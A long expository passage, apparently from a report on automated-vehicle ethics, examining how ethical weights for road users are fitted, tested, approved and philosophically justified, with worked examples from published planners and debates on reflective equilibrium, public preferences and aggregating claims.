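Dilemmas are rare, so weights that applied only to them would hardly ever affect what a vehicle does. In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues also use weights in normal driving, because they think the software should limit the risk to other people in every situation. In normal driving, the weights affect how much room the vehicle leaves other people and how early it slows down.

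### Weights in normal driving

The planner in the chapter is a Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions with uncertain results. The software gives each step a reward, which is a number that is higher for better driving. It then takes the action that promises the highest total reward, with later steps counting for less. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} s_{\text{perf}} + s_{\text{traf}} + \sum_i w_i\, s_{\text{prox},i} & \text{if there is no collision} \\ w_i\, c_{\text{col}} & \text{if the vehicle hits road user } i \end{cases}$$

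The performance term $s_{\text{perf}}$ depends on how well the vehicle keeps its position and direction and how quickly it approaches its destination. The term $s_{\text{traf}}$ covers obedience to the traffic code. The closeness term $s_{\text{prox},i}$, which is always negative, penalises the vehicle for converging with the path the software predicts for road user $i$. The collision cost $c_{\text{col}}$ is a fixed negative number.

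The team's 2020 planner penalized closeness to a truck as much as closeness to a child, and hitting a truck as much as hitting a child. The weight $w_i$ changes this by scaling the penalties according to the road user's valence relative to that of the vehicle's own passengers. It stays the same throughout the encounter. If a cyclist's weight rises from 1 to 1.5, a closeness penalty of −2 becomes −3, which makes slowing down or moving over score better by comparison.

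A weight fitted to dilemma situations, the method Evans and colleagues propose, may not suit normal driving. In a dilemma the weight multiplies expected harm, and a good harm scale already accounts for a pedestrian's fragility. In normal driving it multiplies closeness, which ignores fragility. A pedestrian weight of 1 could therefore be right in a crash and far too low when the vehicle is driving past. The chapter uses different symbols for the two weights and does not say whether they should be equal. Developers could use the same weight for both if they replaced the closeness term with the probability of a collision times the harm it would cause.

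### How speed and comfort settings can cancel a weight

Suppose a vehicle is coming up behind a cyclist. The closeness penalty is −2 if the vehicle passes at its current speed and −1 if it slows down. Passing without slowing down earns 1.5 more points for progress. With a cyclist's weight of 2 and a progress weight of 1, slowing down reduces the weighted penalty by 2 points and the weighted progress score by 1.5, so the vehicle slows down.

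Suppose passengers complain that the vehicle is too slow, and engineers raise the progress weight to 1.5. Slowing down still saves 2 points but now loses 2.25, so the vehicle passes the cyclist without slowing down. The cyclist's weight is still 2 in the code, but the vehicle behaves as it would have with a cyclist weight of 1.33 and the old progress weight.

For this reason, Evans and colleagues want developers to fit the ethical weights before the others. Machine learning could then estimate the remaining settings from recorded traffic, while the developers keep checking that the ethical weights still have the intended effect. These repeated checks are essential because fitting the cyclist's weight first would not have prevented the problem in the example. Recorded traffic also includes drivers who pass cyclists too closely, and settings fitted to their behaviour will tend to reproduce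 it.

Errors in reward functions are common even without ethical weights. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published reward functions and found flaws in nearly all of them. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the main safety standards for road vehicles contain no definition of safety that a developer could put into a reward function.

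Another approach is to keep risk out of the reward and limit it separately. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, train a simulated vehicle to earn as much reward $J$ as possible while its expected risk cost $D$ stays below a limit $\eta$:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

Here $\pi$ is the driving policy. If the policy exceeds the limit during training, the software increases the penalty on risk until the policy complies. Raising the reward for speed can't override the limit the way it overrode the cyclist's weight. But the limit applies to average risk, so a policy can meet it even if a few trips are very dangerous, as long as many others are safe. Once average risk is below the limit, training also doesn't reward reducing it further.

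Li and Okhrin treat all road users equally in the risk cost, though they note that developers could add weights for vulnerable people. Their reward does distinguish between road users, deducting 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist and 10 for hitting a vehicle, a ratio of 1.5. But a collision also forfeits the 25 points the vehicle would earn for reaching its destination, so the full losses are 40 and 35, leaving aside the points for speed and progress along the way. The destination reward, which has nothing to do with pedestrians or cyclists, therefore lowers their weight relative to vehicles from 1.5 to 1.14.

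Experts seem to want safety to be hard to override. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from academia and six from industry, partly about a car stuck behind a cyclist. The specialists consistently put safety first and were willing to trade off comfort and efficiency depending on the circumstances.

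### Weighting principles instead of people

Geisslinger and colleagues weight ethical principles in their planner, so nobody has to rank people. At each time step, the software generates many candidate trajectories and sorts them into four levels of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the vehicle uses it only if no trajectory in a higher level is available. The software then scores each trajectory in the best available level and follows the one with the lowest score. The score covers risk, comfort and progress if valid trajectories exist, but only risk if none do, so comfort settings can't affect the choice in an emergency.

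The risk cost is

$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone involved.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- $J_M$ is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
- $J_R$ is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger.

(The published formula has $J_B$ again in the last term, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should be $J_R$.)

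The earlier example of the passenger and the cyclist, with harms of 4 and 4 under action A and 1 and 6 under action B, shows how this works. Dividing by ten puts the harms on the planner's scale of 0 to 1. If the harms are certain, nobody is responsible and $\gamma$ is 1, the costs are:

| Principle | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Difference in risk | 0 | 0.50 |
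| Greatest harm | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.80 | 1.45 |

The vehicle chooses A, which it would do under the weighted sum only if the cyclist's weight were above 1.5. The concern for equality and for the worst-off person protects the cyclist here, but it would protect the passenger in the same way if the harms were reversed. Principle weights therefore suit people who want to avoid very unequal crashes, but they can't represent the view that a cyclist should come before a passenger who faces the same harm.

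Developers could calibrate these weights with benchmark scenarios too. If the desired outcome is A, the weights must satisfy $0.05\,w_B \le 0.50\,w_E + 0.20\,w_M$. This condition is linear in the weights, so the methods for fitting personal weights also work here.

The responsibility discount reintroduces personal weights. Each person has a responsibility $r_i$ between 0 and just under 1, and the average counts only $1 - r_i$ of their risk. The planner must divide $J_R$ by the number of road users, as it does $J_B$. The printed formula omits this division, and with four people present, any responsibility above 0.25 could then make the planner treat risk to that person as a benefit. The software assigns responsibility when a predicted collision lies outside the area that a person could legally reach. People in motor vehicles also get a small responsibility based on the vehicle's mass, whatever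 they do. If it is 0.1 for people in cars and 0 for pedestrians, this has the same effect on the average as a pedestrian weight of 1.11.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways, some recorded in real traffic and some written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner shifted some risk from pedestrians and cyclists to the vehicle compared with the selfish one. The risk to pedestrians and cyclists fell by more than the vehicle's rose, but they still faced the highest risks.

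The simulated crashes support this less clearly, because total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The test is therefore good evidence that the planner redistributes predicted risk, but weak evidence that it redistributes injuries. The researchers left out the responsibility discount because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle.

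The test used equal weights for all the principles, as an example, but equal weights don't give the principles equal influence. If a collision has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and a harm of 0.5, the risk is 0.0005, while the greatest harm is 0.5, a thousand times larger. The power $\gamma$ is meant to correct this. With $\gamma$ set to 10, the 0.5 shrinks to about 0.001, so the choice of $\gamma$ can matter more than the choice of weights.

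Geisslinger and colleagues say the values should come from a social consensus among all road users, and they plan user studies to find out what people prefer. They also want to let users choose the values, since preferences may differ between countries, cultures and individuals. These aims conflict if the user is a passenger, because the passenger's choice changes the risk for people outside the vehicle who have not agreed to it.

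### Risk from other people's perspectives

Suppose an automated vehicle overtakes a slower car through its blind spot and cuts in front. The manoeuvre may seem low-risk from the automated vehicle's sensor data, but the other driver didn't see it coming and may react badly. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that estimates risk from each road user's perspective, accounting for how severe a crash would be for that person and how uncertain they are about what the vehicle will do next.

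Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the vehicle's side and for ignoring differences in both severity and uncertainty. The criticism about uncertainty is fair, but the one about severity is wrong because Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula can give the two sides of a crash different harms. They also cite a published objection that some of the planner's principles can oppose each other, which is true but is also why the principles need weights.

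Their study covered 683 scenarios at T-junctions, merging points and on a motorway. An egoistic version of the planner minimised risk from the vehicle's perspective, an altruistic version minimised it from everyone else's, and a collective version minimised the average of the two. They ran the altruistic and collective versions with low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective one raised the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. At the T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the vehicle also covered about 1% less distance with the collective version.

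The altruistic version had the worst total. It put the vehicle at much higher risk but didn't consistently make other people much safer than the collective version did. The three versions are in effect three settings of a passenger weight, and the results suggest that lowering it to zero does little to help anyone. A developer who finds a very low passenger weight in the acceptable range should therefore check whether a moderate one protects other people nearly as well.

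These figures come from the same risk estimates that the planner minimises, so some improvement was to be expected. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty about other road users by hand, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. As in Geisslinger and colleagues' test, the other road users did not react to the vehicle.

### Scenarios held back from fitting

Weights that work on the scenarios used to fit them may still fail on new ones, as the altruist profile's weights did when the oncoming car was empty. Developers can catch such failures by reserving some benchmark scenarios for testing.

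Developers need to hold back whole scenarios for testing, rather than individual answers. Gros and colleagues divided their data by individual answer in the five-part test of their survey model, so they had almost certainly fitted the model to other people's answers to every scenario in the test. Its accuracy of 63.8% measures how well it predicts more answers to familiar scenarios. It could do worse on the unfamiliar scenarios a vehicle will meet.

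If the weights give the desired outcome in all of 20 randomly chosen scenarios held back from the fitting, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a failure. Developers should run the same test with equal weights. If the fitted weights pass 19 scenarios out of 20 and equal weights pass 18, the fitting has made very little difference.

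If the weights fail on a test scenario and the developers adjust them until they pass, that scenario has become part of the fitting, and the developers need a new one for testing.

### Errors in harms and probabilities

Even in the scenarios used for fitting, a small error in the inputs can reverse the vehicle's choice. The fit to the altruist profile, with both cars weighted at 1, allowed pedestrian weights from 0.67 to 0.77. If a developer picks the midpoint, the vehicle makes the wrong choice at 15 m/s when the pedestrian's true harm is more than 7% above the estimate, and at 7.5 m/s when it is more than 7% below. If the estimation errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, the vehicle makes the desired choice only about three times out of four at each speed.

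Errors in probabilities matter just as much. One example is the mismatch in the street case, where Evans and colleagues use 0.9 for the other party's harm in a swerve but 0.8 for the passengers'. The 0.8 can't be right, because the only other result has a probability of 0.1 and the two should add up to 1. Using 0.9 throughout gives:

| | Published probabilities | 0.9 for both parties |
|---|---|---|
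| Passengers' expected harm at the wall, 15 m/s | 12.64 | 14.22 |
| Passengers' expected harm at the wall, 7.5 m/s | 4.86 | 5.46 |
| Lowest acceptable pedestrian weight | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Highest acceptable pedestrian weight | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so none of the earlier weights survives. With a pedestrian weight of 0.725, for example, the corrected totals at 7.5 m/s are 5.87 for the wall and 5.47 for the pedestrian, and the vehicle hits the child when it should hit the wall. The midpoint weight fails well before the probability reaches 0.9. With the other figures unchanged, it works only if the probability is between about 0.77 and 0.83, and nobody can predict the success of an emergency swerve that precisely. (The correction doesn't rescue the egoist profile, which still has no acceptable weights.)

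Developers can look for weights that tolerate such errors by writing the inequalities for several versions of the harms and requiring the weights to satisfy all of them. If both cars have a weight of 1, no pedestrian weight satisfies both columns of the table. If the oncoming car's weight is 2, pedestrian weights from 0.55 to 0.62 satisfy both. But robustness alone is a poor reason to count harm to the oncoming car's occupants twice as much as harm to the passengers. If people wouldn't accept that weight on its merits, developers should conclude that the scenarios are too close to call.

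### Misclassified people and situations

A wrong label can change both the weight and the estimated harm. Suppose the cyclist in the earlier example has a weight of 1.8 and pedestrians have a weight of 1.2. With the same harms, the vehicle would choose action A to protect a cyclist but action B if the person were a pedestrian. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road could get either label, so whether the vehicle protects them would depend on the label. If the software instead averages the two weights according to its confidence in each label, the vehicle switches from B to A when its confidence that the person is a cyclist passes 50%.

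To test for this, developers can swap each road user's label for each one the sensors might plausibly confuse it with, and record which mistakes change the vehicle's choice. If two types of road user are often confused, giving them the same weight would at least stop the weights from making the mistake worse. The published simulations don't test the effect of such mistakes. Li and Okhrin assume that the vehicle perceives everyone reliably, and Evans and colleagues assume perfect observation.

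The software can also misjudge the situation. Evans and colleagues' vehicle stops using the driving reward only when it predicts a dilemma situation. If it wrongly predicts that braking will work, it keeps using a reward in which a crash with a given person carries the same penalty at any speed. Developers can test the switch by moving a pedestrian a few centimetres at a time, from where braking just succeeds to where it just fails, and checking that the vehicle's behaviour doesn't change abruptly.

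Gros and colleagues face the same difficulty, because their model uses different weights for critical and non-critical scenarios. The vehicle would have to tell them apart in real time, and they warn that misclassifying borderline scenarios could lead to inconsistent decisions. A scenario can also change category, for instance when hard braking reduces the likely harm from death to a bruise.

### The spread of harm over many trips

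Developers can't tell from single scenarios whether a set of weights is steadily moving risk onto one group. To find out, they need to simulate a very large number of trips and add up the harm separately for passengers, people in other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They should also separate children from adults, even if the weights don't depend on age, because poorer detection of children could have the same effect as a lower weight.

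Averages are not enough to compare sets of weights, because two sets could cause the same total harm, one through many bruises and the other through a few deaths. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore also report how much the total risk varied between scenarios. Neither planner was clearly more consistent on this measure. The risk varied slightly less under the egoistic planner when other road users' uncertainty was low or moderate, and less under the collective planner when it was high.

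The rarity of harm is the main practical difficulty. If one trip in 100,000 contains a dilemma, a million simulated trips will contain about ten, too few to compare groups. Li and Okhrin had a similar problem in training because the risk cost was nearly always close to zero, so they made the software learn more often from the rare dangerous moments. Testers can likewise start most simulations from dangerous scenes, then scale the results by how often such scenes occur in real traffic. They would have to estimate that frequency from traffic records, and an error would distort the comparison between groups.

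### Records, approval and refitting

A list of weights means little without the assumptions behind it. The developers should record:

- the decision rule, the harm scale and the injury data behind it
- each benchmark scenario in full, its desired outcome and who decided it
- any judgments they dropped or relaxed to make the rest fit
- the acceptable range, the weights they picked from it and the reason for picking them
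- the speed, comfort and traffic-rule settings in force at the time
- the results of every test, including the failures

The vehicle should also log its estimates during an emergency, including each road user's label, the expected harms and the total for every action. Investigators could then work out whether a bad outcome came from the weights or from a sensing error, such as labelling a child as a bollard.

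In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) suggest that approval authorities could score a vehicle's planned paths without seeing the manufacturer's source code. Their method can also work backwards from a chosen path to the weights that might have produced it. If the approved passenger weight is 1 but only a weight above 2 can explain a vehicle's choices, something has changed since approval. Their overtaking example also shows why authorities should look at behaviour as well as weights. With equal weights for a policymaker, the driver and a cyclist, the highest-scoring path passed the cyclist with the smallest gap and crossed a line that the vehicle was not allowed to cross.

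Engineers can approve the harm estimates and the test results, but the desired outcomes are moral judgments. Whoever had the authority to set those outcomes should also approve the final weights, and should be shown them as descriptions of who gets hit in which crash. Someone independent of the manufacturer should repeat the tests, because manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers.

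Approval can't be permanent. Evans and colleagues expect developers to keep reviewing valences and moral profiles as the law, public opinion and the number of automated vehicles change. Gros and colleagues propose a fuller process, which they call a socio-technological feedback loop. It consists of four connected loops:

| Loop | What happens in it |
|---|---|
| Governance | Regulators and others keep the rules within legal and moral limits |
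| Design | Designers turn people's preferences into rules for the vehicle |
| Development | Engineers build the system and check it against the design |
| Operation | Operators adapt the vehicle to its setting and report what happens on the road |

Lessons from operation feed back into the other three loops. Gros and colleagues have not yet done this. Their next step is to show people simulated decisions by the fitted model, explain which considerations determined each one, and ask whether they agree. Persistent disagreement would be a reason to add an attribute or change the formula. The explanations could lead people to accept decisions they would otherwise have rejected, so it would be wise to show some participants only the decisions.

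Some changes should trigger a refit immediately, such as a new harm scale, a new decision rule or a law that forbids one of the weights. A change to the speed or comfort settings should at least trigger a new run of the benchmark scenarios, and so should a new vehicle model, because its mass and bonnet height alter the harms. A single shocking crash is a weaker reason to refit. The developers should add it to the benchmark scenarios if they include nothing like it, but have people judge it alongside the other cases. If the developers respond to that crash alone by raising one person's weight, they may also change the outcomes of other crashes that nobody has checked.

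## Whether a good fit justifies the weights

Suppose two panels judge the crash in which action A causes a harm of 4 to both the passenger and the cyclist, while action B causes a harm of 1 to the passenger and 6 to the cyclist. The first panel prefers A, so its developers set the cyclist's weight at 2. The second prefers B, so its developers set it at 1. Each weight fits its panel's judgment perfectly, and could still do so after a hundred more scenarios if the panel answered consistently. We therefore can't use the quality of the fit to decide which panel is right.

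The circularity objection to calibration is that developers choose the weights to reproduce certain verdicts about the benchmark scenarios, so they can't then cite the agreement as evidence for the verdicts or the weights. A regulator who asks why harm to a cyclist counts double will learn only that some people wanted the car to make particular choices in those scenarios. If those people were prejudiced, the weights will reproduce their prejudice.

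Fitting is useful because a failed fit shows that some verdicts conflict with each other or with the decision rule, as with the egoist profile, and a successful fit extends the verdicts to new crashes. But a panel that judged twenty crashes never said that the vehicle should multiply harms by weights and add them up. Its verdicts support the vehicle's choice in a twenty-first crash only if there is also a good argument for that rule.

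### Reflective equilibrium

The best reply to the objection appeals to reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments about cases, which John Rawls proposed and many moral philosophers use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, people match principles to their initial judgments and correct only small irregularities. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and they may give up any judgment.

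Evans and colleagues' one-sentence proposal is narrow at best, because the desired outcomes stay fixed and the search changes only the weights. To count as wide reflective equilibrium, the procedure would also have to:

- collect verdicts from people who understand the cases and don't stand to gain from the result
- try several decision rules on the same verdicts
- find a reason for each unequal weight that doesn't come from the verdicts themselves
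- return conflicts to the people who gave the verdicts, who could then change a verdict, a weight or the rule

The independent reasons are the strongest answer to the circularity objection. The philosopher Norman Daniels requires background theories to draw support from judgments other than the ones the principles already match. Suppose a survey yields a pedestrian weight of 1.5, and the developers defend it by saying that people on foot deserve extra protection. If their only evidence is the same survey, they have only repeated the result. They could argue instead that people who create a danger should bear more of it. They can test that principle on factories that pollute rivers, and use crash records to check whether pedestrians endanger others less than drivers do. Baumberger and Brun, who also write on the method, similarly require that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility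 of their own, in addition to being coherent.

Rawls also suggested discarding judgments that people make with hesitation. The philosopher Joseph Raz objected that low confidence makes a judgment likely to be given up during reflection but is no reason to dismiss it beforehand. Raz's policy seems better for calibration, because people hesitate most over the cases near the tipping point. Without those cases, the developers would be left with easy verdicts that fit too wide a range of weights to be much use.

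The method doesn't determine whether to change the verdict or the formula when they conflict. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, a paper on applying the method to public policy, admits that this still needs work. To resolve the conflict in the egoist profile, a panel could abandon its verdict that the car should hit the child at 7.5 m/s, or keep the verdict and add a bend to the formula. The software's failure to fit the verdict would be a poor reason to abandon it. A better reason would be that belted passengers can survive a slow crash into a wall much more easily than a child can survive being hit.

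Two careful panels may also end up with different weights. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that following the method conscientiously doesn't guarantee justified conclusions. On this view, the panels should find where they diverged and ask whether either would now decide differently. If neither would, both sets of weights may be equally defensible, and someone with political authority would have to choose between them.

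Bergmann and colleagues began such a comparison for automated vehicles. They compared the choices people made in their driving simulation with the German Ethics Commission's rules and found no equilibrium between them on self-sacrifice, age or the protection of people on the pavement. They propose explaining and debating the reasons for the rules in public, then reconsidering the rules if attitudes still don't change. This leaves both the rules and the public's judgments open to correction.

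### Public acceptability as a source of moral weight

Philosophers disagree about how much the public's judgments should count in setting the weights. Evans and colleagues wanted vehicles' ethics to be acceptable so that people would adopt the vehicles, and they saw this as a reason to prefer moral theories that don't overturn common-sense morality. But they thought it just as wrong to rely on public judgment alone, since human behaviour includes prejudice and selfishness.

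The argument from adoption is that using the public's preferred weights would save lives because more people would buy the cars. This doesn't imply that the public is right. Suppose the morally best weights would lead to 1,000 road deaths a year, because few people would buy the cars, and the public's weights would lead to 800. That would be a strong reason to use the public's weights. But the reason would disappear if people came to trust cars with the morally best weights, and it would apply just as well if the public wanted cars to spare its own ethnic group. The argument therefore needs a separate moral principle to limit which public preferences the cars may follow.

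There are other reasons to listen to the public. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane point out that no ethical theory is generally accepted, and that the theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers. Ignoring everyone else would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". They also think that an intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it and nobody has traced it to a bias, and that in a democracy, public support counts in favour of a policy. Noothigattu and colleagues go further by designing a system that, in the absence of agreed principles, takes the option that society, as represented by its voters, considers least catastrophic.

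But popular preferences can reflect prejudice. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane note that the Moral Machine never asked whether people would rather spare members of their own ethnic group, nation or religion. Smaller studies have found that many people put compatriots first, and that some discriminate by race, class or disability. Nobody should program such preferences into a car, however strong they are. The survey's designers therefore made a moral choice when they decided which questions to ask. The philosopher John Harris rejected the whole exercise and called the survey "useless" as a guide. Poszler and colleagues warn more generally against the naturalistic fallacy, which here means concluding that a car should do something because people prefer it.

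In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues reply that a valence is meant to ensure that factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability affect the decision when considering physical harm alone would lead to an unacceptable one, and that it shouldn't measure somebody's popularity.

This is a better account of valences, but it gives them a different basis. If vulnerability, fairness and liability determine who gets a higher valence, a popular preference counts only when one of them supports it. Yet the same chapter says that valences should reflect a population's "common sense" about dilemmas, and it lists gender as a possible criterion. Gender has no obvious connection with fairness or liability, and any difference it makes to injuries belongs in the harm scale, as vulnerability generally does.

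Developers can check whether a preference rests on a particular reason by testing a case where that reason doesn't apply. Savulescu describes a survey about ventilators in which people favoured younger patients even when the older ones would live just as long afterwards, so extra years of life can't be the whole explanation. Savulescu suggests that the younger person also deserves more life because they have had less so far. People should suspect that the preference is a bias unless they find this convincing. If they do, they have a reason for an age weight, though German law would forbid using one.

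*Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* (2026), a paper on deliberately infecting research volunteers, summarises a procedure that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane propose for this kind of filtering. Researchers gather the views of the public and experts, screen them for bias and prejudice, and then look for overlap between the remaining views and the main ethical theories.

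Savulescu applies the idea to a choice between rescuing one sailor and rescuing five. In a survey about a similar choice, 107 of 109 people chose to save the five, and the other two chose to toss a coin. Utilitarians would also save the five. So would people who had to choose a policy without knowing which sailor they would be, because saving the five gives each of them a five-in-six chance of survival.

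This kind of overlap can support saving the greater number, and perhaps giving pedestrians a weight above 1. It helps much less in choosing between 1.3 and 1.8, because the theories that favour pedestrians don't specify a weight.

### Equal moral worth

Another objection, which applies to unequal weights from any source, is that everyone's life matters equally, so a unit of harm should count the same whoever suffers it and every weight should be 1.

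People can accept that lives matter equally and still reject this conclusion. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane explain that moral theories interpret equal standing differently. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness and pain equally, which leads directly to weights of 1. Kantians appeal to everyone's shared dignity, and many would object to trading one person's harm against another's at any weights. Egalitarians may want everyone to face equal risk. Contractualists imagine people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be.

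In the passenger and cyclist example, someone behind the veil would face an average harm of 4 under action A and 3.5 under action B. Someone who only wanted to minimise their own expected harm would choose B, as the vehicle does with equal weights. Someone more worried about the worst result would choose A, because it avoids the harm of 6. They would still choose A if the passenger and the cyclist changed places, so their choice doesn't support giving the cyclist a higher weight.

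Equalizing exposure to risk is a more promising reason for unequal weights. Suppose a pedestrian faces three times as much expected harm per hour in ordinary traffic as a car passenger. If the two have equal weight in emergencies, most of that gap will remain. A pedestrian weight above 1 would narrow it, with the aim of treating people more equally overall.

Poszler and colleagues propose weights partly to compensate for the different amounts of risk that each group brings to traffic. Their illustrative weights are 1.0 for pedestrians, 0.8 for cyclists and 0.5 for people in motor vehicles. They describe the effect as "double" protection for vulnerable people, which is accurate because their harm estimates already differ between groups. In the collision between their vehicle and a pedestrian, the estimated harm is 0.2 to the vehicle's occupant and 0.9 to the pedestrian.

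The worked example doesn't show what effect the weights have. The vehicle can hit an oncoming car, a car in front, a pedestrian or a wall, and it hits the oncoming car. It would make the same choice if all the weights were 1.

A weight meant to offset danger should shrink as the danger does. Developers should therefore be able to say whether they would lower the pedestrian's weight to 1 if walking became as safe as riding in a car. If they would, the weight can express equal concern for people who face unequal danger. If they would keep it above 1, they need another reason, or they are ranking pedestrians above passengers. Their motive can't be inferred from the fit, because either one could produce the same number today.

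Age weights need a different defence. Harris once suggested that everyone has an equal claim to life-saving treatment until they have had a "fair innings" of about 70 years. This treats people equally over a whole life, but it doesn't support the example hierarchy. Under his view, a child and a 40-year-old would have equal claims and an 80-year-old a weaker one, whereas the hierarchy places old pedestrians above adult ones.

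### Adding up different people's claims

Even with equal weights, the weighted sum in Evans and colleagues' 2023 chapter adds together harms to different people, which their 2020 theory, following Scanlon's contractualism, had ruled out. (The 2020 paper wasn't entirely free of counting either, since it ranks groups by how many members they have in the higher classes.)

In the street case, what the vehicle does depends on whether it compares what each person stands to lose, one at a time, or adds up those losses. At 15 m/s, hitting the wall instead of the child spares the child 11.00 units of expected harm. Hitting the child instead spares each of the three passengers 10.18 units, if each faces the published harm for their car. If the vehicle compares people one at a time, the child has the strongest claim and the vehicle hits the wall, as it would even with thirty passengers. If it adds up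 the claims, the passengers' total is 30.54 units, and it hits the child.

A higher weight for the child could reverse the second result. With three passengers, the weight would have to be above about 2.5, allowing for the small risk to the two people in the oncoming car. With thirty passengers, it would have to be above about 15, and the vehicle would then hit the oncoming car, since hitting the wall would be worse for all thirty. Whatever the weight, enough people in the vehicle would outweigh the child, so anyone who thinks the number of people shouldn't matter here needs a different rule.

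Philosophers usually discuss the problem with medical examples. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether preventing some number of cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving one young adult's life, and whether preventing some number of mild headaches could. A utilitarian answers yes to both, because enough smaller harms add up to more than a death. Someone who always helps the worst-off person answers no to both. Voorhoeve answers yes for paraplegia and no for headaches.

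Voorhoeve cites an online survey of 532 people in which 64% gave his pair of answers, 31% said no twice and only 4% said yes twice, as the weighted sum requires. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the figures don't represent the public.

Trivial harms to passengers can outweigh a death on a bus, though they seldom do in a car, because a bus carries more people. Suppose an automated bus with 60 people aboard can either scrape along a wall, bruising all of them, or kill a pedestrian. If a bruise counts as 0.02 of a death, the bruises add up to 1.2 deaths, so with equal weights for all road users the bus kills the pedestrian.

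Voorhoeve's rule adds up claims only if they are "relevant", meaning strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. A claim is strong enough if a person who had it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's competing claim. People may save themselves from paraplegia, but not from a headache, instead of saving a stranger's life. Critics have accused Voorhoeve of building the rule to produce the desired verdicts, and one might similarly accuse developers of choosing weights to produce the verdicts they want. Voorhoeve appeals to reflective equilibrium, and the test about strangers gives the rule some support beyond the original verdicts. Mann (2026) also defends and develops this kind of view in a doctoral thesis.

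A rule like this might reconcile Evans and colleagues' two positions. The vehicle could add up serious injuries while ignoring bruises whenever a life was at stake. Their 2020 paper cites Voorhoeve's *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014) as a source for its model of claims, and Voorhoeve counts Scanlon among the earlier defenders of a similar view. So the tradition Evans and colleagues borrowed from doesn't require a complete ban on adding claims.

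But no set of weights can reproduce such a rule. Suppose a death counts as 1, losing a leg as 0.3 and losing a finger as 0.06, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Saving five legs (1.5) then takes priority over saving one life (1), and saving 30 fingers (1.8) takes priority over saving five legs. But saving the life takes priority over saving the fingers, because a finger is irrelevant to a life. These priorities form a cycle, which ranking the options by their totals can't produce. In *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, Privitera (2017) argues that such cycles cause two problems for the theory and that Voorhoeve doesn't solve them.

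Engineers could program the relevance test as a filter before the sum, but someone would have to choose the cut-off. The theory would also need extending, because Voorhoeve considers only cases where the outcomes are certain, the harms have natural causes, and each group's claims are either all relevant or all irrelevant. In a crash, the outcomes are uncertain, the vehicle causes the harm, and one passenger may break their neck while another is only bruised.

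Evans and colleagues could also apply the restriction to the choice of rule instead of to the vehicle's calculations. Contractualists ask whether anybody could reasonably reject a principle, and the 2020 paper leaves that question to the human designers. A principle requiring vehicles to add up harms might pass this test if it lowered everyone's lifetime risk. This seems the more workable repair, but they would have to give up the claim that the restriction governs the vehicle's own deliberation. They would also still have to justify the principle to people who never ride in cars and so bear the risks without the protection.

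### Alternatives to fitted weights

Developers could use a simpler rule instead of fitting weights. The table applies several such rules to the street case at 15 m/s. Each vehicle counts as one road user except in the second row.

| Rule | Vehicle hits | What someone must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Wall | Whether to count vehicles or people |
| Equal weights, counting each person | Child | The same |
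| Strict priority: child, oncoming car, own passengers | Wall | The order, and how close counts as a tie |
| Smallest largest harm, without weights | Child | Whether to adjust for near-ties |
| Limit on risk to people outside | Wall, for any limit from 1.57 to just under 12.57 | The limit |
| Equal chance for each action | Any of the three | How to divide up the actions |

Every rule except the lottery also needs a harm scale, and the choice of scale can decide the result. Under the fourth rule, the vehicle hits the child rather than the wall only because the child's expected harm (12.57) is just below the passengers' (12.64). Correcting the scale for a child's fragility would make the vehicle hit the wall instead.

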